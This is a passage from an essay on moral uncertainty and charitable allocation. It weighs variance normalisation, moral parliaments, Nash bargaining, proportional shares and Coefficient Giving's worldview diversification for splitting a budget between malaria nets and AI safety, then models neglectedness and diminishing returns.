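MacAskill and colleagues want a way to combine theories whose scores have no common scale. They aim to give theories "equal say", so that a theory's influence across many decisions depends only on the person's credence in it. To do this, they rescale each theory's scores so that every theory has the same *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The person then maximises expected choiceworthiness using the new scores.

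In the two-cause example, the longtermist scores might be 4,000 for AI safety and 0 for nets, and the present-focused scores 1 for nets and 0 for AI safety. After rescaling, each view gives its better cause +1 and its worse cause −1. Weighted by the foundation's credences, nets score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and AI safety scores −0.2. An even split scores 0, so the foundation should buy only nets. R no longer affects the result, but the foundation still gives nothing to AI safety. It would do the same with credences of 51% and 49%.

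A third cause could get the whole budget if it did well on both views. Suppose preparing for pandemics is 70% as good as nets on the present-focused view and 70% as good as AI safety on the longtermist view. If each cause is scored as a share of the best score on each view, nets get 0.6, AI safety gets 0.4, and pandemic work gets the highest score, 0.7.

The rule also makes the decision depend on which other options are available. Suppose nets score 10 and AI safety 0 on the present-focused view, with the scores reversed on the longtermist view. Then someone applies for money to run a dangerous drug trial on malaria patients. The trial scores −50 on the present-focused view and 0 on the longtermist view, because it has no effect on the far future. Adding it widens the spread of present-focused scores so much that, after rescaling, the gap between nets and AI safety shrinks to 0.38 on that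 view, compared with 2.12 on the longtermist view. Multiplied by the foundation's credences, the gaps become 0.23 and 0.85, so the whole $100 million moves from nets to AI safety, even though nobody would approve the trial.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss a similar case in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* and suggest a repair. When measuring the spread, the foundation can leave out any option that some alternative beats on every view, which excludes the drug trial. MacAskill and colleagues could avoid the problem by measuring the spread over every conceivable option, but nobody could do that in practice. They tentatively prefer to use only the available options, and admit that others could reasonably disagree.

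A more basic difficulty for the foundation is that MacAskill and colleagues recommend giving theories equal say only when the theories have no common scale. If a theory implies that a decision is low-stakes, they think people should represent it as low-stakes for that theory. A foundation that is unsure only whether future people count seems to have a common scale already, so it has no justification for rescaling the scores.

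However, a common scale can be harder to find than it looks. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, with *prioritarianism*, which gives more weight to the worse off. In their example, prioritarians value a person's lifetime welfare at the square root of the number of years lived. Giving a 16-year-old nine more years is worth 9 units to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian. Giving a 64-year-old nine more years is also worth 9 to the utilitarian, but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second, even though on both theories saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one.

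### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before each vote. They believe a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions. But the person actually follows the option with the most votes, so she never has to act on a very unlikely view just because it won a lottery. Because the delegates are imaginary, she can assume they keep believing in the lottery, whereas real politicians would soon notice there wasn't one.

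This can produce a compromise that few delegates would have chosen first. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates matter too, 10% that all animals do, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. The theory she finds most likely recommends the pie, and the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. But the delegates would probably agree on the curry, because many strongly object to the pie and some to the linguine, while nobody minds the curry much.

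The foundation's parliament has 60 delegates for nets and 40 for AI safety. If they can't agree, the majority wins and nets get everything. They could agree to split the money 60/40, but with constant returns neither side gains by it, since a 60% chance of $100 million is worth as much to the nets delegates as $60 million for certain. Diminishing returns would give them a reason to make the deal. A real lottery held separately for each of 1,000 grants of $100,000 would almost always give nets between $57 million and $63 million, while Newberry and Ord's majority rule would give nets the full $100 million.

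Their main worry about the parliament is that its decisions can be cyclic. Suppose a foundation gives equal credence to three moral theories. The first ranks nets first, AI safety second and work on factory farming third. The second ranks AI safety first, factory farming second and nets third. The third ranks factory farming first, nets second and AI safety third. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer nets to AI safety, two-thirds prefer AI safety to factory farming, and two-thirds prefer factory farming to nets. If the foundation puts these choices to the parliament one at a time, it may make a series of decisions that is worse on every theory than another series it could have made. Deciding everything at once would avoid this, but nobody can plan every future grant in advance. Newberry and Ord think that avoiding fanaticism almost necessarily brings this kind of inconsistency.

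### Bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the voting with a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. The formula starts from a *disagreement point*, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. For each option, the foundation works out how much better the option is than the disagreement point on each view, raises each gain to the power of its credence in that view, and multiplies the results. It then picks the option with the highest product.

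Let x be the share of the budget that goes to nets. If the disagreement point is the worst available outcome on each view, the gains are proportional to x and 1 − x, and the foundation maximises

x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4.

The product is 0 if either cause gets nothing, 0.50 for an even split, and highest, at 0.51, when x is 0.6. The foundation therefore spends $60 million on nets and $40 million on AI safety.

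R has dropped out, so the best split doesn't depend on it. If AI safety does a trillion times more good on the longtermist view than anyone thought, the product grows by the same factor for every possible split, and the best split stays the same. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the foundation never has to find an exchange rate between its theories.

But the split does depend on the disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious way to choose one, since theories don't literally negotiate. Suppose AI safety is a third as good as nets on the present-focused view, because a catastrophe would kill people alive now, and the disagreement point is making no grants. AI safety grants then count as a gain on both views, and the best share for nets falls from 60% to 40%, a drop of $20 million, even though the foundation's credences haven't changed.

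Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that the formula makes the foundation indifferent between dividing the budget 60/40 and flipping a weighted coin to decide which cause gets everything, because the expected gains are the same. Most people who want to divide their giving wouldn't be just as happy with the coin. If they want to divide it because they dislike risk, the formula doesn't capture their reason.

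The result also changes if the foundation bargains over several decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She thinks a total utilitarian theory and common-sense morality are equally likely to be right. The choice about the money matters far more on the utilitarian theory, while not killing matters far more on common-sense morality. The table lists the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

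| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

Under the formula, if Jenny treats the choices separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she treats them together, she should let the two die and give the whole $1 million to reducing extinction risk, since that option is nearly ideal on both theories. This is awkward for a funder who hoped that bargaining would protect present people. Once the bargain covers conduct as well as money, the entire budget may go to longtermist work in return for respecting ordinary moral rules. But those rules include keeping promises. If the funder has already promised to pay for work on present AI harms, breaking that promise would count heavily on the common-sense view, so a bargain that covers conduct might still protect the money.

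Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concluded in 2019 that bargaining was probably worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the paper they published in 2024, they concluded that it was neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

### Property rights and proportional shares

The simplest argument for splitting donations between causes starts from a donor whose credence is split between moral theories. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, by the philosopher Harry Lloyd, considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. It seems appropriate for her to divide her donations 60/40, a response that Lloyd calls Proportionality. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that philanthropists, including the donors behind Coefficient Giving, already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this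 way, but that no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supported the practice.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose the Moral Marketplace Theory. The donor imagines an agent for each theory and gives that agent a share of her money equal to her credence in the theory. The agents may spend their shares as they like or make deals with one another. If they can't find a deal that benefits both, each spends its own share. The foundation would then give $60 million to nets and $40 million to AI safety, whatever the value of R. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's formula to decide which deal the agents would make, but their disagreement point is the proportional split, so their version guarantees a 60/40 division in this example and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's doesn't.

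Trade stops the agents from wasting the money. In one example, Jane splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which she should pay for a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong and she should pay for contraception. If each agent spends its share separately, the two programmes cancel out. Both agents think malaria nets do some good, so they agree to spend everything on nets instead. A foundation could face a similar problem with AI. If one of its moral views favoured faster development, to cure people who are ill now, and another favoured slower development, to avoid extinction, separate grant programmes might cancel out. The agents would then do better to fund something that both approved of.

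The split also depends on what the present-focused view requires. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has some credence in the view that he must give his savings to save a child's life, but more in common-sense morality, on which he may give the money or buy a car. Common-sense morality permits either use of its share, so George may give everything away or give only the share that goes with the demanding view. Likewise, if the foundation's 60% is in a view like Charlotte Unruh's, on which people may choose whom to help, it may divide the money or put all of it into AI safety. Proportional shares guarantee money for people alive now only if the foundation has credence in a view on which helping them is best.

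This matters even more for the pledge about AI. An agent who wants to save as many living people as possible will spend the $60 million on nets, not on auditing hiring software. The foundation will fund the audit only if it has some credence in a view on which injustice matters in its own right, as Crary and Loi and colleagues believe. If it has 10% credence in such a view, and algorithmic discrimination ranks above other injustices on that view, the audit gets $10 million. An advocate of prison reform or land rights could reasonably ask why algorithmic discrimination should rank above those causes.

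Proportional shares are less useful when the foundation faces a choice it can't divide, such as whether to publish a dangerous finding or withhold it. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest either a lottery in which each agent's chance of deciding equals the credence in its theory, or taking the option most likely to win that lottery. One of them finds the lottery plausible, but another considers it "wildly unattractive" when the choice is whether to push a man in front of a trolley.

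A deeper objection is that this rule can give too little weight to the stakes. The longtermist agent gets $40 million whether AI safety is twice as good as nets or 40 trillion times as good. The rule also gives money to views that a funder finds almost absurd. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. A donor who maximised expected choiceworthiness might have to give it everything, however little she believed in the religion. Under the marketplace rule, a foundation with 1% credence in the religion gives it $1 million, unless the agents find a better deal. This is much better than giving it everything, but the trustees may still find the grant hard to explain.

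### What a principled split costs

Moral uncertainty can therefore give a foundation a principled reason to divide its money, but the foundation has to accept that the size of the stakes doesn't settle where the money goes. If it divides $100 million 60/40 between nets and AI safety, the $60 million it spends on nets saves about 15,000 lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population, the same $60 million would save an expected 60 million lives if it went to AI safety. Multiplying by the foundation's 40% credence in the longtermist view still leaves 24 million. Someone who thinks those 24 million lives are a decisive reason to move the money has gone back to maximising expected choiceworthiness.

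The foundation must also explain why it treats moral doubt differently from factual doubt. Suppose it has 40% credence that software would matter as much as people do, and that the value of AI safety depends on this. If its doubt is factual, about whether software could be conscious, AI safety gets the whole budget because a 40% chance of an enormous benefit is enough. If its doubt is moral, about whether conscious software would count, AI safety gets $40 million. Like Sophie with her chicken, the foundation may not know which kind of doubt it has, even though the distinction changes AI safety's funding by $60 million.

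Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the two kinds of doubt differ. Gamblers can measure every outcome in dollars, while a theory of absolute prohibitions and a theory of total welfare may share no unit. They also find it more natural to seek a compromise between moral theories than to bet on one of them. They claim only that this leaves the case for expected choiceworthiness unsettled. Their point about units is strongest when the foundation is undecided between very different theories, such as one about rights and one about welfare, and weaker when it agrees with longtermists about everything except whether future people count.

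A funder who avoids the problem this way also has to give up a popular longtermist argument for its own work, that even a 1% credence in longtermism is enough to put AI safety first. It can't consistently use that argument to persuade a sceptical donor and then reject it when a critic asks why it still buys bed nets.

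## Worldview diversification as a funder's policy

Coefficient Giving has bought malaria nets for years despite knowing the longtermist argument well. It also funds farm animal welfare, and it gives far more to AI safety than any other funder and at least ten times as much as almost all of them, according to the forum post *two coefficient givings beat one twice as big*. It calls this policy *worldview diversification*, which means dividing a budget among several sets of moral and empirical assumptions instead of spending it all on what does the most good under one of them.

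Alexander Berger, its chief executive, said in an interview that the internal logic of many causes can be "a little bit totalizing", and that a funder may want to step back before committing fully to one. He gave the example of caged hens, where some people think a day in a cage is about as bad for a chicken as for a human, while others wouldn't trade any human experience for any number of chicken-days. A funder who weights these views by their probabilities will probably spend either everything or nothing on chickens, and Berger thought both were mistakes.

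### The 2016 case for several causes

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the original argument in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. A worldview is broader than a moral theory because it also includes beliefs about facts and about how to handle uncertainty.

Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. Open Philanthropy estimated that $1 spent on corporate campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, that is worth 100 hen-years, at a cent each. GiveWell estimated that bed nets saved a year of human life for about $100. If a hen-year matters as much as a human year, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as nets. If a human year matters 100 times as much as a hen-year, the campaigns still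 do 100 times as much good, and if chickens don't matter, the campaigns do none. The two causes do about as much good as each other only if the value of a chicken falls in a narrow range.

It seems likely that one worldview is far better than the rest, and a funder that wants to do the most good should put all its money behind it. Karnofsky accepted that a foundation can take that risk, because doing no good with its money carries no special penalty comparable to an investor's bankruptcy.

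Karnofsky declined the bet because he didn't trust the calculation enough. Some people say the far future should come first even if there is a 99% chance that the arguments for this are wrong. He observed that these people have left themselves no realistic way to change their minds. He also had doubts about the whole method of modelling expected value, and all things considered he thought the plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark". If they are, and if returns diminish, dividing the money among them can do the most good even by a single measure. But he admitted that this argument fails if one worldview's opportunities are better by orders of magnitude, which is what Greaves and MacAskill claim about the far future.

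His other main argument doesn't depend on the worldviews being similar in value. He imagines ten people who each care about a different cause and must agree on how to use money before they know who will have it. They might agree that anyone who becomes very rich will divide the fortune equally among all ten causes. Karnofsky guessed that, in causes like AI safety, ten times as much money does only about twice as much good. A rich person who keeps the agreement would therefore do about half as much for her own cause as she could have. In return, each person's cause would receive a tenth of the fortune, instead of nothing, if someone else got rich. Most people would probably accept this agreement, and Open Philanthropy is in the position of the person who got rich.

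This is an argument from fairness, and it applies only to donors with a lot of money. Karnofsky didn't think diversification made sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the others.

### Buckets of capital

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published an update, also by Karnofsky, on how it might put the idea into practice. Instead of using a single benchmark for everything, it planned to divide its capital into *buckets*, each with its own worldview and its own standard for grants. The main worldviews were "long-termist", "near-termist" counting only humans, and "near-termist" counting animals too. A grant to reduce extinction risk would compete with other long-termist grants rather than with grants for bed nets.

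The size of a bucket would depend partly on credence, estimated as roughly the chance that someone would endorse the worldview after long reflection. It would also depend, up to a point, on the stakes. Suppose a funder has 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another, and the second would offer opportunities 1,000 times as good if it were correct. The second should then get more than 20% of the money, but not nearly all of it.

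Karnofsky also wanted to honour *fairness agreements*, deals that imaginary agents for each worldview would have made before they knew the facts. For example, the agents might have agreed to give long-termist buckets extra money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within 100 years was above some level, and to give near-termist buckets extra if it was below some lower level. The funder would then enforce the deal based on the actual risk. Karnofsky thought this favoured long-termism, because opportunities to reduce catastrophic risk seemed surprisingly good.

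Karnofsky expected at least half of the capital to go to long-termist buckets, although he was still sceptical of the population ethics behind them. He put the chance well above 10% that he would one day come to believe that, because of future generations, preventing extinction matters at least a trillion times more than a count of present lives suggests. A 10% chance of a trillionfold difference would lead a funder maximising expected choiceworthiness to prioritise preventing extinction over other causes, but Karnofsky still proposed to keep money for those causes.

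Karnofsky explained his reluctance with another example about hens. Suppose cage campaigns do 2,500 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities, by a measure that gives chickens some weight. Then someone finds a treatment for a rare disease that is 1,000 times as good as those charities and costs only $1 million. By that measure, the money should still go to the hens, but he saw a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment. He proposed that a funder should take an opportunity that is extraordinary under one plausible worldview if doing so gives up only an ordinary amount of good under another.

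About 10% of the capital would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky wrote that he wouldn't be living up to his moral standards if he gave nothing or a trivial amount to proven ways of helping poor people to save money for speculative projects on things like AI. He thought less than 1% would clearly be too little, and more than half would be too much if other opportunities looked far better.

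He also described these grants as a costly signal of good values. He suspected that a version of himself who had never studied AI risk would distrust Open Philanthropy without them. Other board members mostly didn't share this reasoning, but thought the grants gave some protection against self-deception. Critics may find it calculating to help the poor partly to look trustworthy, but a funder that gives up a tenth of its capital to send this signal has done much more than make a promise.

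### Four worldviews and no common scale

Berger wrote in his annual letter that Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving reflected its growing work with several donors, and a newsletter by Klemin announced a new explanation of worldview diversification at about the same time. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing generally favours evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
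- Global Catastrophic Risk aims to prevent unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- Scientific and Technological Progress looks for improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another.
- The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to other animals.

Coefficient Giving no longer uses the long-termist label. Someone who cares only about people now alive could hold its Global Catastrophic Risk worldview, since a pandemic that killed a billion of them would be an extraordinary harm. Coefficient Giving has also dropped the fairness agreements. It now says that it generally divides money according to how credible or well supported it finds each worldview, and that it has no precise formula.

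Its main argument is that worldviews are often *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no obvious common scale. The 2018 update showed why this matters with the example of chickens and people, and the same problem arises with present and future lives. Suppose a funder has 10% credence in a view on which preventing extinction is worth 10²⁴ lives, and 90% credence in one on which it is worth only the eight billion lives of people today.

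1. If the funder uses one present life as its unit, preventing extinction is worth an average of 0.1 × 10²⁴ + 0.9 × 8 billion, or about 10²³ lives.
2. If it uses preventing extinction as its unit, saving one present life is worth 1/10²⁴ on the first view and 1/(8 billion) on the second. The weighted average is about 1/(9 billion), so preventing extinction is worth about nine billion lives.

Both calculations use the same views and credences, but their answers differ by a factor of more than ten trillion. Unless the funder has a reason to prefer one unit, it can't say what its credences imply.

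A longtermist can reply that a present life is the natural unit for comparing the two views, since both value saving one. Karnofsky found one of the two ways of comparing chickens and people more intuitive than the other. The claim that worldviews are incommensurable is more convincing when Coefficient Giving contrasts one that prizes reciprocity and social bonds with one that adds up welfare over millions of years.

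The 2018 update has a better argument for this dispute. Many people reject longtermism because they distrust radical conclusions based on speculation about the distant future, and they think such speculation has a poor record. If a funder uses an expected-value calculation to assess this distrust, a speculative number about the distant future will dominate the result, so the assessment relies on the method that the sceptic doubts. The problem remains even if everyone agrees on the value of a life.

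Neither argument justifies dividing the money. If two worldviews share no scale, then splitting the budget is not better, by any shared standard, than giving everything to AI safety. To justify the split, the funder also needs a principle of fairness, such as Karnofsky's agreement among people who don't know who will be rich, or the proportional shares that Kaczmarek and colleagues defend.

Coefficient Giving admits that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard", but considers this acceptable given how deep the uncertainty is. It also describes incommensurability as controversial. It says it might choose differently if it came to believe that one worldview overwhelmingly dominated the others, so its support for people alive now is conditional.

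Events in 2026 mildly tested that support. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its grantmaking in those fields reported expecting transformative AI sooner than before and described a rapid increase in AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving was also significantly increasing its grants for global health and farm animals, which fits the policy. But its total giving was growing, so it didn't have to cut one cause to fund another.

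### Giving up the single measure

Coefficient Giving has stopped using expected value to choose between worldviews. Loi and colleagues said longtermists must do this before they can treat present harms as comparably important. Because Coefficient Giving openly rejects the first premise of the five-step argument, it can sincerely promise money to people alive now, however many people may live in the future.

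The 2018 update gives some evidence that the philosophy is a rationalisation, as a critic could suspect. In it, Karnofsky admitted that he had no satisfying account of why straightforward charity mattered and that his fellow board members shared the intuition but not his reasons. If so, the funder wanted to help poor people and then looked for a justification, whereas the critics' charge is that longtermist funders don't really want to help them.

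### Sempere's objection

The policy may still be wasteful. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), Sempere argues that a funder that gives each cause the same sum every year could do better by every worldview's standards at once.

Suppose a foundation gives $100 million a year to malaria and the same amount to AI safety. The table shows what the last $1 million achieves in each cause, and the next $1 million would achieve about the same. A "point" is a reduction of one in a billion in the chance of catastrophe.

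| | Last $1 million for malaria | Last $1 million for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 lives | 3 points |
| Year 2 | 300 lives | 1 point |

If the foundation moves $1 million from malaria to AI safety in the first year, it saves 100 fewer lives but reduces the risk by 3 more points. If it moves $1 million the other way in the second year, it saves 300 more lives but reduces the risk by 1 point less. Over the two years, it saves 200 more lives and reduces the risk by 2 more points for the same money.

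A foundation that leaves the budgets unchanged also values a point inconsistently. Keeping the money in malaria in the first year makes sense only if a point is worth at most about 33 lives, but keeping it in AI safety in the second year makes sense only if a point is worth at least 300. The foundation can't defend this by saying that lives and points are incommensurable, because the swap is better on both worldviews, and seeing this doesn't require comparing lives with points.

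The objection is strongest against fixed annual budgets, and the 2018 plan was more flexible. Each bucket would hold capital, and the funder would decide whether to make a grant now or save the money by comparing the grant with the last dollar it expected to spend from that bucket. The funder could then hold back $1 million from the malaria bucket in the first year and spend $1 million early from the AI bucket, with the same result as the swap. Coefficient Giving reasoned this way in July 2026, when it said that expecting transformative AI sooner was a reason to spend "a fixed pot" of global health and wellbeing money faster.

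But Open Philanthropy also wanted stable budgets and gradual changes, because programme staff need to plan and causes take years to develop. A charity can't easily hire people if its funding goes from $100 million one year to $20 million the next. Stable budgets bring back some of the waste that Sempere describes, but the stability may be worth it. A funder could avoid some of that waste by rebalancing every few years.

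Sempere accepts that trade between worldviews would probably fix the problem but calls such repairs "hacks". The rate at which imaginary agents exchanged lives for points would depend on how stubbornly or skilfully each bargained. Sempere thinks a funder would probably do better to ask itself how much it values each outcome, and estimates that developing better comparisons would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million. But these comparisons would rely on estimates for speculative longtermist work, which Sempere says are very rudimentary, so a funder that took this advice today would replace a rough division of its budget with an equally rough exchange rate.

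If Sempere is right, a funder that practises worldview diversification should move money between years and causes more freely. Even then, the funder would have been inconsistent at worst, not insincere, and it wouldn't need to put everything into AI safety.

### Present AI harms in the near-term budget

Worldview diversification reserves part of a funder's budget for people alive now, but work on discriminatory software or AI surveillance still has to compete with malaria nets for that money.

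Coefficient Giving tries to hold much of its near-term work to a similar standard. GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving's threshold for funding GiveWell's recommendations was about the same as for its other global health opportunities. When Coefficient Giving increased its support in July 2026, its most important reason was to bring the two funding bars closer together. It therefore still tries to maximise impact within the near-term budget, where nets compete with other options for funding.

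Bednets set a high bar for work on present AI harms. At $4,000 per life, $1 million spent on nets saves 250 lives. To match that, a $1 million audit of hiring software would have to spare 25,000 people a harm a hundredth as bad as dying. For someone with 50 years left, that is like losing half a year of healthy life, which is a lot for one unfair rejection. Other near-term work may be more cost-effective than nets. Reid cites a 2026 grant for contraceptives that GiveWell rated at roughly 19 times its benchmark.

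Political campaigns might be more cost-effective than audits because a law can protect so many people. A $1 million campaign with a 10% chance of sparing 250,000 people the same harm would be as cost-effective as the nets. But its backers would need to defend both estimates to a funder whose global health worldview favours measurable results.

Work on present AI harms doesn't fit the AI budget well either. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* describes a fund that supports technical safety research, governance, training and urgent new projects to reduce the risk of global catastrophe and help society prepare for major advances. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* similarly concerns "worst-case potential risks". Some governance grants may improve the systems people use today, but that isn't their stated purpose. The global health and wellbeing side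 has its own call for proposals on what transformative AI could mean for its portfolio.

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have said publicly how it would rank work on present AI harms. Its stated aims and standards suggest that such work would usually lose to bed nets in the near-termist budget and to catastrophe prevention in the longtermist one. The competition could be even tougher, since Karnofsky thought some work on catastrophic risk might also deserve near-termist money purely for its benefits to people alive now.

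Coefficient Giving could get around this by adding a worldview on which injustice matters in its own right. None of its four current worldviews includes that idea, but it says the four aren't exhaustive. Donors who already hold such a view can also support one of Coefficient Giving's funds without supporting the rest.

Open Philanthropy's work on criminal justice reform is a useful precedent. In 2018 Karnofsky wanted to continue it for at least several years because it had fairly near-term goals and helped the organisation connect with other donors, not because it did the most good on any worldview. A programme on wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition might have similar practical advantages. There may be an opening for one, because Coefficient Giving announced in September, in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), that it was looking for new areas that could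 absorb much more money.

As it stands, the policy justifies spending on present suffering but doesn't justify a pledge to fund work on present AI harms. A funder that made such a pledge could keep it most reliably by setting money aside specifically for that work, as Open Philanthropy did for straightforward charity.

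## Neglectedness and diminishing returns

A funder wouldn't have to set money aside for present AI harms if work on them did enough good per dollar to justify funding it anyway. Defenders of the pledge say this can happen when the work has few other funders, because the first grants in a field tend to go to its best projects. If so, a foundation could rank AI catastrophe far above discriminatory software and still fund work on both while maximising expected value.

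### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually put this argument in the form of a checklist. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written for people choosing careers, compares problems by their scale, neglectedness and solvability, and by how well they suit the person. The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* leaves out the person, renames scale and solvability, and writes the three factors as ratios:

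- Importance is the good done for each 1% of the problem that people solve.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem they solve for each 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources.

When a funder multiplies the three together, the percentages cancel and leave the good done by one more dollar.

Suppose hiring software will unfairly reject a million applicants, and a 1% increase in spending on the problem would spare 1,000 of them. If the field spends $10 million a year, that increase is $100,000, or $100 per applicant spared. If the field already spends $1 billion, the increase is $10 million, or $10,000 per applicant spared. The software is just as harmful in both cases, but an extra dollar does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

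The calculation is about the good the next dollar would do, which can be far less than the average dollar has done. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, each $100 that NASA had spent on its search for large asteroids by 2012 did about 1,700 times as much good as $100 spent on finding the remaining ones would do now. Astronomers have already found nearly all of them, so a donor who relied on the programme's record would overestimate what a new donation would achieve.

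The hiring example assumes *logarithmic returns*, meaning each doubling of a field's funding does as much good as the last. Each time total spending doubles, an extra dollar does half as much good as before. One reason to expect this pattern is that people rarely know how hard a problem is. If a solution is as likely to cost $1 million as $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same chance of success.

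It is only a starting guess, and readers of the forum post offered good counterexamples. When Covid appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing. Another reader had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors but gave up after finding no organisations to fund. In cases like these, the first dollars do less good than later ones. Present AI harms look more promising, since groups like AlgorithmWatch already exist and could hire more people.

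A field may also be neglected because it has few good funding opportunities. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that neglectedness predicts the value of the next dollar less well the more other funders share your values. If those funders choose sensibly, they will already have moved into any field with unusually good opportunities. A foundation that cares about injustice should therefore ask why other foundations that care about it haven't paid for more audits of hiring software.

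A funder shouldn't count neglectedness twice. *Against neglectedness*, another forum post, argues that 80,000 Hours gives the factor too much weight. If a funder has already estimated what the next dollar would do for malaria nets, AI safety and an audit, those estimates reflect how much money each cause has. Adding a bonus for the audit because few people fund audits would be a mistake.

### Dividing $1 billion

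A simple model can show how much a funder that maximises expected value would give to people alive now if returns diminish. Suppose the next dollar does s^(−η) units of good for a present cause that has already received s dollars, and R × s^(−η) units for preventing catastrophe when that cause has received the same amount. The exponent η determines how quickly returns fall, and R is the ratio of the second benefit to the first. Let x be the foundation's spending on the present cause and y its spending on preventing catastrophe.

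1. If the next dollar does more good in one cause, the foundation should move money there. It has the best split when the next dollar does the same good in both: x^(−η) = R × y^(−η).
2. Dividing both sides by y^(−η) gives (x/y)^(−η) = R.
3. Raising both sides to the power −1/η gives x/y = R^(−1/η).

If η is close to 0, returns are nearly constant and the foundation should put almost everything into one cause, as in the five-step argument. Returns are logarithmic at η = 1 and fall faster at η = 2, where doubling the money for a cause cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter. Karnofsky's guess that ten times as much money does about twice as much good in causes like AI safety implies an η of about 0.7.

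The table shows how much of a $1 billion budget would go to the present cause if nobody else gave to either one. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured η for these causes and the values of R come from the rough estimates discussed earlier.

| R | Assumption behind it | η = 0.7 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹³ | 10²⁴ future people | Less than a cent | Less than a cent | $158 |
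| 4,000 | 10¹⁴ future people | $7,000 | $250,000 | $16 million |
| 32 | Only people alive now count, and the chance of AI catastrophe is 10% | $7 million | $30 million | $150 million |
| 3.2 | Only people alive now count, and the chance is 1% | $160 million | $238 million | $359 million |

Diminishing returns justify the pledge only if R is modest. With R at 3.2, the present cause gets a substantial share however steeply returns fall. With R at 4,000 and logarithmic returns, it gets $250,000 of a $1 billion budget, which might pay a couple of researchers for a year. A foundation that divided its money this way could truthfully say it had funded both causes, but few people would think it had kept its promise. Even $250,000 is generous, because under the formula the first dollar in any cause is infinitely valuable, so every cause gets something.

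This would change only if returns fell faster than seems plausible for any field of research. When R is 4,000, η would have to be about 3.8 for the present cause to get $100 million, and doubling the money for AI safety would then cut the value of the next dollar by 93%. On the main estimate, η would have to be above 14, and doubling the money would divide the value of the next dollar by almost 20,000.

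Coefficient Giving still uses Karnofsky's argument that diminishing returns are a reason to fund several worldviews, but concedes that the argument "has less force when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger than the rest", as one does in the top two rows.

The table also makes the present cause look better than it should by giving the foundation only two options. Money moved out of AI safety doesn't have to go to people alive now. If the future holds 10¹⁸ people, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that strengthening health systems does 8,000 times as much good as bednets, counting only the protection against extinction from a pandemic. A longtermist who ran out of good AI projects should fund health systems next. Greaves and MacAskill also suggest funding research into what would help the far future, or investing the money until there is a better opportunity. To justify funding bednets,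 a longtermist would have to show that they do more good than all of these options, and an audit of hiring software would have to do more good than bednets too.

### When other people already pay

Other donors' money also uses up good opportunities, so a foundation should work out how much each cause ought to get from everyone and pay for whatever is missing. In the logarithmic case with R at 3.2, a foundation acting alone would give $238 million of its $1 billion to the present cause. If other donors already give that cause $313 million and give nothing to AI safety, the foundation should put its whole $1 billion into safety.

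That others already fund work on present harms is a poor defence of a funder pledge, because it is a reason for the foundation to give that work less, and perhaps nothing. It fits much better with the society pledge, which doesn't commit the foundation to paying for both kinds of work itself.

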